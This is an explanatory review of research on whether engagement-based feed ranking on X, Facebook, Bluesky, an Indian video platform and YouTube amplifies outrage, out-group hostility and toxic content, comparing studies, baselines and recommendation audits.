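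Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same method to six other sets of tweets and found the effect in only two, about COVID-19 and the Mueller report. When they added the original study's controls, such as the author's number of followers, the COVID-19 effect disappeared. They then counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. This count predicted retweets in four of the six sets, and in five of the six it was a better predictor than the count of moral-emotional words. People don't share tweets because of these letters, but longer tweets contain more of every letter, so length, or something associated with length, could produce this pattern. A similar explanation could account for part of the link between moral-emotional words and retweets.

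The association has since held up better than those six sets suggested. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original study on 849,266 messages, using an analysis plan registered in advance, and found 15 per cent more sharing per moral-emotional word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 12 per cent, with a margin of error from 6 to 19 per cent. These results make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't settle whether the words cause the sharing, which is the question raised by the count of Xs, Ys and Zs.

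Part of the dispute comes from the word lists, which don't distinguish accusations from jokes. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a report on work in progress, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model to assess each tweet in nine sets, three from the 2017 study and six from Burton and colleagues. Moral content was associated with more retweets in all the sets except those on same-sex marriage and the Women's March. However, this result concerns moral content of any kind, because the calculation accounts for emotional and moral-emotional wording separately. It supports the broad idea that moralising spreads, but provides little evidence about whether moral emotion in particular causes the spread.

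Naming the other political side is much more strongly associated with sharing than using moral language is. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, gathered 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. They used eight datasets, one for each combination of platform, political side and type of account. In each, they counted words that referred to Democrats or Republicans, including politicians' names, along with emotional and moral-emotional words.

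| Kind of word | Average change in shares per word | Range across the eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the other side | +67% | +29% to +180% |
| Negative emotion | +14% | −2% to +45% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% | +5% to +17% |
| Refers to the author's own side | +5% (not statistically significant) | −25% to +37% |
| Positive emotion | −5% | −11% to +4% |

The average effect of a word about the other side was 41 per cent for news outlets and 99 per cent for members of Congress, whose followers are presumably more partisan. But the word lists measured mentions, which can be civil. One of the most popular posts about the other side, shared 82,886 times, was a liberal outlet's announcement that the House had impeached Donald Trump, which was also the biggest news of the day. Rathje and colleagues point out that their results are correlational and that they couldn't tell how much the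 platforms' algorithms had contributed. Rasmussen and colleagues' randomised headlines help with both problems, because they show that hostility to an out-group has an effect of its own, though the effect was smaller and was on clicks instead of shares.

*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that people share links to negative articles more, though the size of the effect varies by news site and platform. The effect is stronger for political articles about opposing groups. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* examined political events and found that negative wording in tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, predicted retweets, while positive wording did not.

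Outside politics the pattern can reverse, even on a subject as contested as the pandemic. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* reports that in tweets about COVID-19 research, each positive word went with 7.5 per cent more retweets, while negative words made no difference. This result comes from people who tweet links to scientific papers and may not hold for others.

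### Comments, reactions and watch time

Facebook comments are the nearest equivalent of replies on X. In Rathje and colleagues' data, words about the other side strongly predicted comments and "haha" reactions, and each such word was associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions. Words about the author's own side were associated with 57 per cent more "love" reactions. Emotional words predicted these reactions only weakly, so who a post was about was a better predictor than how heated its wording was.

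Negative news in general draws less engagement than other news. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) studied 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain from January 2020 to April 2024. Negative posts got about 15 per cent fewer reactions and 13 per cent fewer comments than the rest, with no clear difference in shares. The gap was wider for political news, at 17 per cent fewer reactions and 18 per cent fewer comments. Only about an eighth of all the posts were negative.

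Talaga and colleagues argue that if Facebook's algorithm favoured negative content, negative posts should get at least as much engagement as others. This is a fair objection to the claim that feeds reward every kind of negativity, but a weaker one to the claim that they reward provocation, because the study's definition of negative news includes bad events as well as hostile wording. A neutral report of a terrorist attack counts as negative, for example. People may well argue under a post about a rival political party but have nothing to add to one about an attack. The data also combined all of Facebook's reactions, so a fall in "like" reactions could offset a rise in "angry" ones.

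The results also depend on which outlets a study covers. Talaga and colleagues found that, in every country, negative posts did better than other posts at some outlets and worse at others. They think this explains why studies of a single publisher, such as Upworthy, found a stronger preference for negativity. Their result for comments is the strongest evidence against a simple rule that negative political posts start conversations, but it does not rule out the narrower rule that posts about opponents do.

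The evidence on watch time is weaker. Upworthy's tests counted clicks, and a person who clicks on an angry headline may close the page seconds later. Chaslot recalled that divisive videos held viewers longer, and Google claims that people engage more with quality content, but neither statement comes from an experiment that outsiders can check. A ranker that maximises watch time could in principle learn to avoid some of the headlines that attract the most clicks.

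### Cute animals are not neutral

Posts differ in whether they are hostile or friendly, and also in whether they are emotionally charged or flat. A video of a baby animal is friendly and charged, because people watch it for how the animal makes them feel, although the popular contrast between cute animals and angry politics treats the animals as calm. A calm summary of a tax bill is flat.

Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, looked at both differences. They recorded all 6,956 articles that appeared on the New York Times home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008, and found that one in five reached the newspaper's list of most e-mailed articles. A program measured how positive and how emotional the wording was, and people who didn't know the hypothesis rated 2,566 of the articles for awe, anger, anxiety and sadness. The analysis controlled for how interesting,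 surprising and useful an article was, how famous its author was, and how long it spent in each part of the home page.

Readers e-mailed positive articles more than negative ones. They were also more likely to e-mail articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety, and less likely to e-mail sad ones. An article about a treatment that seemed to have cured a patient of AIDS scored high on awe, and one about Wall Street's bonuses scored high on anger. Scientific American's *The Secret to Online Success*, a summary for general readers, says that "causing some emotion is far better than inspiring none at all".

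Readers shared these articles in 2008, before most people had a feed ranked for engagement, and they sent them mainly to friends and relatives. Sending a friend an angry article differs from posting it in front of strangers. The study also had no category for cute animals, and awe, which Berger and Milkman describe as admiration for something greater than oneself, fits a whale better than a kitten. The case for cute content is therefore indirect, based on the findings that positive articles were shared more than negative ones and emotional articles more than unemotional ones.

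If emotionally charged content generally draws more engagement than flat content, the same ranking rule could serve cuter animals to one person and angrier politics to another. Someone who watches animal videos can respond more strongly to a cuter animal, with no hostility involved. Among political posts, Rathje and colleagues' figures suggest that the ones that draw the strongest response tend to be about opponents.

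The studies mostly compare similar items, such as two headlines for one story or two tweets about gun control. They don't show that political posts draw more engagement than animal videos, but feeds can favour provocative content even if political posts don't. When Robertson and colleagues compared topics, stories about government and the economy got fewer clicks than entertainment or stories about people, but negative words raised clicks most in the government and economy stories.

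### Why hostile posts get a response

One explanation is that threats attract attention. From infancy onwards, people notice bad things faster than good ones, and knowing about a danger helps them avoid it. Robertson and colleagues suggest this is why negative headlines appeal to readers, but their finding that words associated with fear lowered clicks does not fit it well. Experiments on what people share have had mixed results. In *From storytelling to Facebook content* (2022), 1,200 people chose which items they would share on a social network, and they chose negative content more than its neutral counterpart. But *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions* describes studies in which Americans more often chose to pass on positive, calm stories. A bias towards threat may make people notice a post without making them want to share it.

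Berger and Milkman's explanation is arousal, the bodily state of being stirred up and ready to act. Anger and anxiety raise arousal, while sadness lowers it. They reasoned that aroused people would share more because sharing is an action. This would explain why anger and sadness affect sharing differently, which a general preference for bad news cannot explain. It also fits Brady and colleagues' 2017 study of tweets, in which sadness went with less sharing on all three topics, though anger went with more retweets about climate change and fewer about same-sex marriage.

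The direct evidence for arousal has weakened. In a 2011 experiment with 40 students, Berger reported that those in a state of high arousal were more willing to e-mail a news article. *Does Physiological Arousal Increase Social Transmission of Information?* describes two repetitions, with 111 and 160 students, that found no effect on their willingness to share news on social media. Both raised arousal by means unrelated to the article. People may still share an article because it made them angry, but physiological arousal alone doesn't seem to be enough. Upworthy's visitors clicked more on sad headlines, so arousal may matter more for sharing something than for opening it.

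A third mechanism is loyalty to a group. Sharing is public, so a partisan who shares an attack on the other party shows friends which side they are on. Rathje and colleagues argue that where people dislike the other party more than they like their own, attacking opponents may be the best way to look like a good member. In their data, words about the other side were associated with more sharing, while words about the poster's own side had no reliable association with it. Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel combine this motive with attention and platform design in *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*. According to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, their model holds that people share moral-emotional posts to reinforce a group identity, that such posts stand out, and that likes and algorithms strengthen both tendencies.

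If display is the motive, hostile content should do better in public actions than in private ones. Robertson and colleagues suggest this may be why anger and fear predict sharing in other studies but didn't raise clicks in theirs. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an analysis of more than a million posts linking to Change.org petitions, in which outrage helped the posts spread but didn't always bring signatures. Display can't be the whole explanation, though, because negativity about out-groups raised Upworthy's clicks by 14.1 per cent, and nobody else sees which headlines a person clicks on. People also seem to be curious about the other side's faults.

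The last mechanism is a matter of accounting. Because friendly and hostile replies count alike, a post can gain from the people it offends, and people often reply to posts that clash with their values. Suppose 500 supporters and 500 opponents of a politician see two of her posts, one calm and one insulting:

| | Calm post | Insulting post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes from supporters | 40 | 50 |
| Likes from opponents | 20 | 0 |
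| Replies from supporters | 5 | 10 |
| Replies from opponents | 5 | 30 |
| Total likes | 60 | 50 |
| Total replies | 10 | 40 |

With these invented numbers, the insult gets fewer likes but four times as many replies, and three quarters of those replies come from people it offended. A ranker that gives a reply ten times the weight of a like would put the insult first for both groups, with a larger lead among the opponents, none of whom liked it.

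It is hard to say how much real engagement comes from a post's opponents. Rathje and colleagues counted comments and "angry" reactions but couldn't see who left them. A conservative furious with the Democrats and a Democrat furious with the post would both have clicked "angry". For retweets, supporters probably matter more. Brady and colleagues estimated the politics of the people retweeting and found that moral-emotional words increased retweets more among those on the author's side. The difference was clear for gun control and climate change. Opponents help a post most when they reply to it without also muting its author or asking to see fewer posts like it.

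## Whether ranking adds provocation beyond what users choose to follow

Hostile posts can be popular even on a platform that doesn't rank its feed. Suppose an angry commentator has 100,000 followers, a calm one has 10,000, and 1% of each commentator's followers like each post. On a chronological feed, each angry post gets about 1,000 likes and each calm post about 100. This difference comes entirely from whom people chose to follow, so like counts alone can't show that a ranker favours anger.

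To measure what a ranker adds, researchers need a baseline, which is a feed the same people could have seen without the ranker. Amplification is how much more often the ranked feed shows a given kind of content than the baseline does.

### What to compare a feed with

Suppose that 30 per cent of the posts in one woman's ranked feed are angry. Whether the ranker has amplified anger depends on the baseline, as these invented figures show:

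| Baseline | Angry posts in the baseline | Angry posts in her ranked feed, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All posts on the platform | 10% | 3 times as many |
| Newest posts from accounts she follows | 20% | 1.5 times as many |
| Posts she would have picked herself | 35% | 0.86 times as many |

She follows angrier accounts than most people do, which doubles the anger in her feed, and the ranker then multiplies it by 1.5. Comparing her feed with the whole platform wrongly attributes both increases to the ranker. If she would have picked even angrier posts herself, as in the last row, the ranker is showing her less anger than she wants.

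Most researchers compare the ranked feed with a chronological one. X makes this easy because it offers a ranked "For You" feed and a "Following" feed side by side. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes one of the largest experiments of this kind, in which Huszár and colleagues worked with Twitter and gave about two million users a chronological feed. They found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but they didn't find that it amplified extreme political groups. Because extreme content isn't the same as provocative content, this result leaves open whether ranking adds provocation.

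The chronological feed is also a biased baseline, because it gives each account space in proportion to how often it posts, which favours news outlets. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts that American users would have seen in each of X's feeds in the summer of 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. News outlets supplied 27 per cent of the chronological feed and 11 per cent of the ranked one. Entertainment accounts had a larger share of the ranked feed (52 per cent, against 42 in the chronological feed), as did political activists (27 per cent, against 22).

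The two feeds also draw on different posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that the For You feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, while the Following feed doesn't. Comparing the feeds therefore measures the combined effect of which posts the system selects and how it orders them.

A third difficulty is that people find accounts to follow in their ranked feeds. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 X users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. The share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than for people who hadn't switched, a relative increase of 60 per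 cent, though the margin of error was wide (2.6 to 15.5 points). So a long-time user's chronological feed already includes posts from accounts they found through the ranked feed, and comparing the two feeds can miss that part of the ranker's influence.

### The same person's two feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tried to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from the effect of whom users choose to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users who each followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets from both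 feeds, mixed in random order.

For each tweet, participants rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated how partisan it was and said whether its author expressed out-group animosity, meaning hostility towards a political group the author doesn't belong to.

The ranked feed scored higher on partisanship and on out-group animosity, by 0.24 standard deviations (SD) each. A standard deviation is the typical spread of a measurement, in this case within the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 SD would move an item from the middle of the chronological feed to above 59 per cent of it. The rise in anger was about twice as large:

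| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Readers wanting to see tweets like these | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

On the same bell curve, a score 0.47 SD above the chronological feed's average is higher than 68 per cent of that feed, and a score 0.75 SD above it is higher than 77 per cent. Tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more sadness and anxiety, and readers said they felt angrier but also slightly happier. Both left-leaning and right-leaning users saw more partisanship and animosity in the ranked feed. Because people might misread tweets by their opponents, Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets, and the results were similar.

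These results rule out the simplest version of the demand explanation, that people see hostile posts because they follow hostile accounts. People could still enjoy the angriest posts by the accounts they follow, since Twitter gives them no way to ask for only those. To test this, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see each tweet. Their answers slightly favoured the ranked feed overall but favoured the chronological feed for political tweets, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when the feed is ranked.

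Milli and colleagues then rebuilt each person's feed from these answers. They scored each of the twenty or so tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the ranked feed, was less partisan, and had fewer tweets expressing out-group animosity.

Most of the improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets by their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own group. Attacks on the opposing group were about as common as before. Since the rebuilt feed reflected people's choices, Clegg could fairly cite those remaining attacks as evidence that users want some of the provocation they get.

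This drawback may be avoidable. When several tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues chose among them at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets with less out-group animosity, hostile content fell sharply and people didn't see more posts from their own side. They also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by Twitter's ranker. A platform with millions of posts might find polite ones by political opponents that people would like to see.

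The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they came from a website where people do online tasks for pay. Milli and colleagues mention that another Twitter audit from about the same time, by Bouchaud and colleagues, also found more emotional content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

### Posts that clash with the reader's values

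*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's two feeds using a different measure. The researchers surveyed 715 American users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and estimated which values the posts in each feed expressed. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values, while the posts that the For You feed amplified tended to clash with them. This held for users of both parties, but in an article that Stuff republished, Epstein and two co-authors say the clash was more than four times as strong for Democrats as for Republicans.

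The three researchers attribute the clash to how people respond to posts. People mostly liked posts that fitted their values but often replied to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the amplified posts resembled the ones people had replied to. The researchers conclude that X's ranker gives the rare replies more weight than the many likes.

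The published weights make this plausible. Suppose the other 93.2 per cent of interactions were all likes. Under Twitter's 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, replies would contribute 6.8 × 13.5 = 91.8 and likes 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6, so replies would make up about two thirds of the weighted total. Under the weights X published in August 2026, their share would be about two fifths. Nobody outside X knows which weights applied in the autumn of 2024, and X's former head of product says the company has since changed how it treats replies.

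Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university summary, goes further, saying that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The researchers' own article doesn't support this. They report that people engage with plenty of posts they agree with, and that the disagreement shows up in replies.

The researchers recorded what X showed people and how they responded but changed neither, so they can't be sure that replies caused the clash. Epstein told 404 Media that X might simply have more right-wing content. The amplified posts were most often about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, while the feed demoted posts about looking after people and protecting nature. If X promoted the same kinds of posts to everyone, they would clash more with the average Democrat's values, even with replies having no effect on ranking.

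Gauthier and colleagues' data suggest that something like this was happening a year earlier, in the summer of 2023. Conservative posts then made up 9.3 per cent of the political posts in Democrats' ranked feeds, compared with 5.4 per cent in their chronological ones. For Republicans and independents, the shares were 54.2 and 52.4 per cent. A general tilt could therefore explain part of the difference between the parties. To separate the two explanations, X could stop counting replies for a random group of users and see whether the clash disappears.

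A post that clashes with a reader's values also isn't necessarily provocative. A polite post about the importance of tradition would count as a clash for some readers, while a furious attack on those readers' opponents might not. This study is better evidence about which responses the ranker learns from than about how much hostility the ranker adds.

### Rankers built by researchers

Outsiders who study X or Twitter can't see everything the company has done to its ranker. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building their own ranker. They used Bluesky, a social network similar to X that lets anyone write a feed for other people to use. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

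For the engagement feed, the system gathered the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week. It then selected those most similar to posts the user had engaged with before and ranked them by how likely the user was to respond. Another group got a chronological feed. The third feed, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", also started from predicted engagement, but it raised the scores of constructive political posts and lowered the scores of toxic political posts and of political posts by people who posted more than five times in a day.

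The engagement feed showed roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80 per cent more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that political posts were 57.3 per cent more common after the election. The effect on toxic posts was smaller, an increase of 13 to 17 per cent according to a set of research notes on the paper. About 6 per cent of Bluesky posts were toxic, so the engagement feed added roughly one toxic post in every hundred.

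This study is the most direct test of the argument that an engagement objective is enough to make a feed more provocative. The researchers wrote the engagement feed themselves, and its score did not reward outrage or politics. No manager had tuned it over the years or rejected a safer version. Choosing popular posts and predicting what each user would respond to was enough to produce more outrage and more politics.

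This comparison is less useful for separating the ranker's effect from people's choices about whom to follow. According to the paper, the chronological feed used posts sampled from all of Bluesky, so it is closer to the baseline in the top row of the table than to the one in the middle row. The comparison shows that engagement ranking selects outrage from what everybody writes. Milli and colleagues' comparison with followed accounts is better evidence that a ranker adds hostility to what a user chose to follow.

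Brady and colleagues also found that, at their peak, toxic posts made up 15.8 per cent of the posts the system picked because they were popular with strangers, and 10.0 per cent of those it picked from the user's own network. Few participants had encouraged this by engaging with toxic posts. According to the research notes, only 13.6 per cent ever did, and the most active 5 per cent of participants produced three quarters of all such engagement.

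On Bluesky, a small number of people responded to toxic posts, and the system then showed those posts to many others who had never responded to one. This is closer to the two-label program with a single tally for all users than to the popular explanation, in which a ranker discovers each viewer's weakness and exploits it. On a platform that relies more on personal history, the same minority would have less effect on everyone else's feed.

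The feeds also changed how people saw one another. After the election, people with the engagement feed thought the parties disliked each other more, by about 3.5 to 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers had expected them to overestimate how acceptable others found toxic political posts, having seen so many. Instead, these users thought others were less tolerant of toxic posts than they really were. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that people see the arguments that follow such posts and conclude that their network disapproves. (Northwestern University quotes him as describing the opposite error, but that would have been the result the team expected, and the same release says the result surprised them.)

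After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. Brady takes this as evidence that platforms can reduce divisive content without losing their users. However, the study required participants to open Bluesky twice a day and engage with something at least three times a week, so it is a poor test of whether they would have used the diversified feed as much if nobody had asked them to.

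Part of the improvement in the diversified feed also follows from its design. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself", but the scoring formula included a term for toxicity, so a drop in toxic posts shows that this term worked. The feed still supports the prediction that a different objective will produce less provocation from the same users and the same supply of posts, but this doesn't establish that reducing the influence of frequent posters is enough.

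### What happens to use when ranking stops

Kalra (2024), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, directly measured how much use a platform loses when it stops personalising feeds. She worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok that had nearly 200 million users. In February 2023 it stopped personalising the feeds of about one million people and continued personalising them for about four million others. The first group saw posts drawn at random from everything in their language. Users had agreed to tests in general when they created their accounts, but they didn't know they were in this one, and nobody told them how often to open the app.

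Kalra analysed 231,814 active users who read Hindi. She used a Google tool to identify toxic posts and focused on those attacking India's Muslim minority. During the first month, people with random feeds viewed 27 per cent fewer toxic posts than people with personalised feeds. They also spent 35 per cent less time on the platform, or about five minutes less a day.

People with random feeds viewed about 14 per cent fewer posts overall, which accounts for roughly half of the drop in toxic posts. The toxic share of what they viewed fell by only 8.7 per cent. This means personalisation raised the toxic share by about 10 per cent compared with a random feed, which is close to the increase in toxic posts on Bluesky.

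The average combines opposite effects on different users. Kalra sorted users into five equal groups by how much toxic content they had seen before the experiment. Random posts raised the toxic share of the feed for the two groups who had seen the least and lowered it for the other three. Personalisation had therefore been showing some users fewer toxic posts and others more, like the two-label program with separate tallies.

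The users who had seen the most toxic content reduced their viewing the most, by 23 per cent. In a later survey, the most affected users reported spending more time on other platforms. People with random feeds viewed 27 per cent fewer toxic posts but shared only 20 per cent fewer, so they shared a larger fraction of the toxic posts they saw. Kalra concludes that what people share depends more on their existing tastes than on what the feed shows them.

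Her results support two of the explanations. The ranker increased the amount of hateful content people saw, as the objective explanation predicts, and the people who saw most of it wanted it enough to look for it elsewhere when it became harder to find. The 35 per cent drop in use under the random feed also gives managers a reason to keep the ranker. That drop can't be attributed to the reduction in hateful content alone, because the random feed also took away the songs, jokes, greetings and religious posts that people liked. A ranker that lowered the scores of only hateful posts might reduce use far less.

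### More incivility but less politics on Facebook

Facebook's ranker amplified one kind of unpleasant content and reduced others. Guess and colleagues studied feed ranking with Meta during the 2020 US election in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). They gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and compared them with others who kept the ranked feed.

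People with chronological feeds spent less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, including slurs, so ranking had been increasing it. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so ranking had been reducing these.

The increase in politics in a chronological feed may come from how often news pages post. A page that posts twenty times a day has many more chances to appear than a friend who posts holiday photos once a week. A ranker that predicts people will respond to the friend will show fewer news stories, but it can still favour the ones that provoke arguments.

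If Haugen is right that Facebook used calmer settings until the vote, Guess and colleagues tested an unusually cautious version of the ranker for part of the experiment, and the normal version may have added more incivility.

### Why the results differ

The studies used different platforms and baselines, which makes their numbers hard to compare:

| Platform and year | Baseline | What ranking did to the feed |
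|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2023 | Newest posts from followed accounts | Raised out-group animosity by 0.24 SD |
| X, 2024 | Posts from followed accounts | Favoured posts that clash with users' values, especially for Democrats |
| Bluesky, 2024 | Newest posts from the whole platform | Raised toxic posts by 13 to 17% |
| Indian video platform, 2023 | Random posts in the user's language | Raised the toxic share of posts by about 10% |
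| Facebook, 2020 | Newest posts from friends and followed accounts | Raised uncivil content and reduced political content |

Some of the variation comes from the posts available to the ranker. About half the posts in Twitter's ranked feed came from strangers, and on Bluesky, strangers' posts were more toxic. Part of the anger that Milli and colleagues measured may therefore come from including strangers' posts, and a platform could reduce it by showing fewer of them without changing the ranking weights. On the Indian platform, following other people has little effect on what users see, so nearly all posts come from strangers with or without the ranker.

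The signals differ as well. Epstein and colleagues attribute the clash on X to replies, but the Bluesky feed relied heavily on general popularity and still amplified outrage, so a feed can amplify outrage without giving replies a large weight. In Gauthier and colleagues' data from X in 2023, the average post had 13,212 likes and 722 comments in the ranked feed, compared with 2,781 likes and 145 comments in the chronological feed. That is 5.5 comments per hundred likes in the ranked feed and 5.2 in the chronological one. Posts in the ranked feed were therefore much more popular but only slightly more argumentative by this measure. These averages depend mostly on a few very popular posts, so they can't show how the ranker used a particular user's replies.

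Users' politics affect some measures more than others. Milli and colleagues found more animosity in the ranked feeds of both left-leaning and right-leaning users. Epstein and colleagues found a much larger effect for Democrats, but that difference depends on which values X's posts expressed. It might shrink or reverse on a platform with mostly left-wing content, such as Bluesky.

The definitions of hostile content also vary. Milli and colleagues asked people whether a tweet's author was attacking the other side. The Bluesky and Indian studies used the same Google tool, which detects rude or disrespectful comments. One Bluesky post it labelled toxic was full of swearing, but the writer was delighted that somebody had finally fixed a graphics program's interface. A ranker that favoured such posts would look toxic by this measure, though few people would call them provocative. Kalra reduced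 this problem by checking political and religious posts separately. Of the toxic posts in that group, 93 per cent were anti-Muslim.

Despite these differences, ranking raised the amount of hostile or uncivil content on Twitter, Bluesky, Facebook and the Indian platform. A fault in one baseline could produce a false result on one platform, but the baselines have different faults. For example, a chronological feed favours people who post often, while a random feed doesn't. Engagement ranking therefore very likely adds some provocation beyond what people follow or write.

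It is easier to show that ranking adds provocation than to show how much it adds. On the two platforms where researchers measured toxic posts as a proportion, ranking raised that proportion by about 10 to 17 per cent, a much smaller effect than in the two-label program, where provocation fills 95 per cent of the feed. Moral outrage on Bluesky rose much more than toxicity did. Most of the toxic posts people saw on Bluesky and the Indian platform would have been in their feeds without engagement ranking, because other users had written them.

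## Where recommendations lead from animal videos and from political videos

An average over many feeds can hide where individual viewers end up. In the popular story, the same recommendation rule leads someone who watches cute animals to more cute animals and someone who watches politics to angrier or more extreme politics. To test this, researchers have to follow a chain of recommendations from one video to the next and compare the last video with the first. They have done this mostly on YouTube, which says its recommendations account for about 70 per cent of viewing time.

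### How one rule could produce two paths

YouTube's engineers described an early version of their rule in 2016. As Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, explain it, the system compares lists of numbers, much as X does when it searches for posts by strangers. With u as the list for the viewer, which also reflects the video now playing, and vᵢ as the list for video i, it estimates

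probability of watching i next = exp(vᵢ · u) ÷ sum of exp(vⱼ · u) over all videos j

If vᵢ · u, the sum of the products, is larger by 1 for one video than for another, the system calculates that the first is 2.7 times as likely to be watched. Because the system learns the lists from viewing records, videos with the same audience tend to get similar lists. Someone who watches a kitten video is therefore recommended what other people who watched kitten videos went on to watch.

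The formula doesn't refer to anger or politics, so the difference between where animal videos and political videos lead must come from the videos and their audiences. Political videos vary in how extreme they are, roughly from calm election reports through partisan commentary to conspiracy theories. Videos similar to a kitten video show puppies and otters, and are no more extreme.

Even for politics, recommending similar videos isn't enough to move the average viewer towards harsher ones. On an imaginary long ladder of political videos, running from mild to harsh, a viewer might have a 25 per cent chance of moving up a rung after each video, a 25 per cent chance of moving down, and a 50 per cent chance of staying put. After 20 videos, the average viewer is still on the starting rung, but about 8 per cent are at least five rungs higher and another 8 per cent are at least five rungs lower.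 If viewers respond slightly more to harsher videos, so that the chances become 30 per cent up and 20 per cent down, the average viewer climbs two rungs and about 21 per cent climb at least five. Finding a few viewers at the top therefore doesn't prove that the system pushes people upwards, since some can get there even when the average doesn't change.

Hostile replies, which lift insults on platforms that count them, could supply that tilt for politics, while few people argue with a kitten.

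If this account is right, three things should be true:

- Recommendations that start from political videos become angrier or more extreme along the way.
- Recommendations that start from animal videos stay harmless.
- People who watch animal videos rarely get recommendations for extreme politics.

### Tufekci's joggers and vegetarians

The best-known examples don't quite fit this contrast. When Tufekci watched Trump's rallies on YouTube, it recommended white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She then opened another account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and the recommendations soon led to left-wing conspiracy theories about secret government agencies and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Outside politics, she found that videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She concluded that YouTube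 always recommends something more "hard core" than what viewers have been watching.

If she is right, recommendations escalate on any subject that has a more intense version, not only politics. The consequences differ, since a video about an ultramarathon does little harm.

Tufekci described what she saw and didn't count the recommendations that failed to fit the pattern. She also didn't report how often ultramarathon videos lead back to jogging videos. If they do so just as often, she had found two related subjects, not a progression towards more extreme videos. She cited a program that Chaslot ran before the 2016 election, which was many times more likely to end at a pro-Trump video whether it began with Clinton or Trump. That effect pulls everyone in the same direction rather than making each side more extreme.

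### Whether political recommendations become more extreme

Researchers can repeat Tufekci's experiment on a large scale with automated accounts, often called sock puppets. A program plays chosen videos, picks the next one by a fixed rule, and records what the site recommends. Because the researchers know the account's whole history, a person's changing tastes can't explain the result.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 such accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. It then opened a randomly chosen video and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

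The researchers measured a video's political slant by finding who had tweeted it and counting the well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures those people followed. The slant is (R − L) ÷ (R + L), so 30 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones give a slant of 0.5. Over the 20 steps, the average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right ones. More moderate accounts showed no such movement.

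These small changes are weaker evidence against escalation than they look. The averages cover only videos already classed as very left or very right, meaning beyond 0.6 in either direction on a scale that stops at 1, so they have little room to change. Slant also measures a video's audience rather than its content, so a calm interview and a racist rant get the same score if only conservatives share them.

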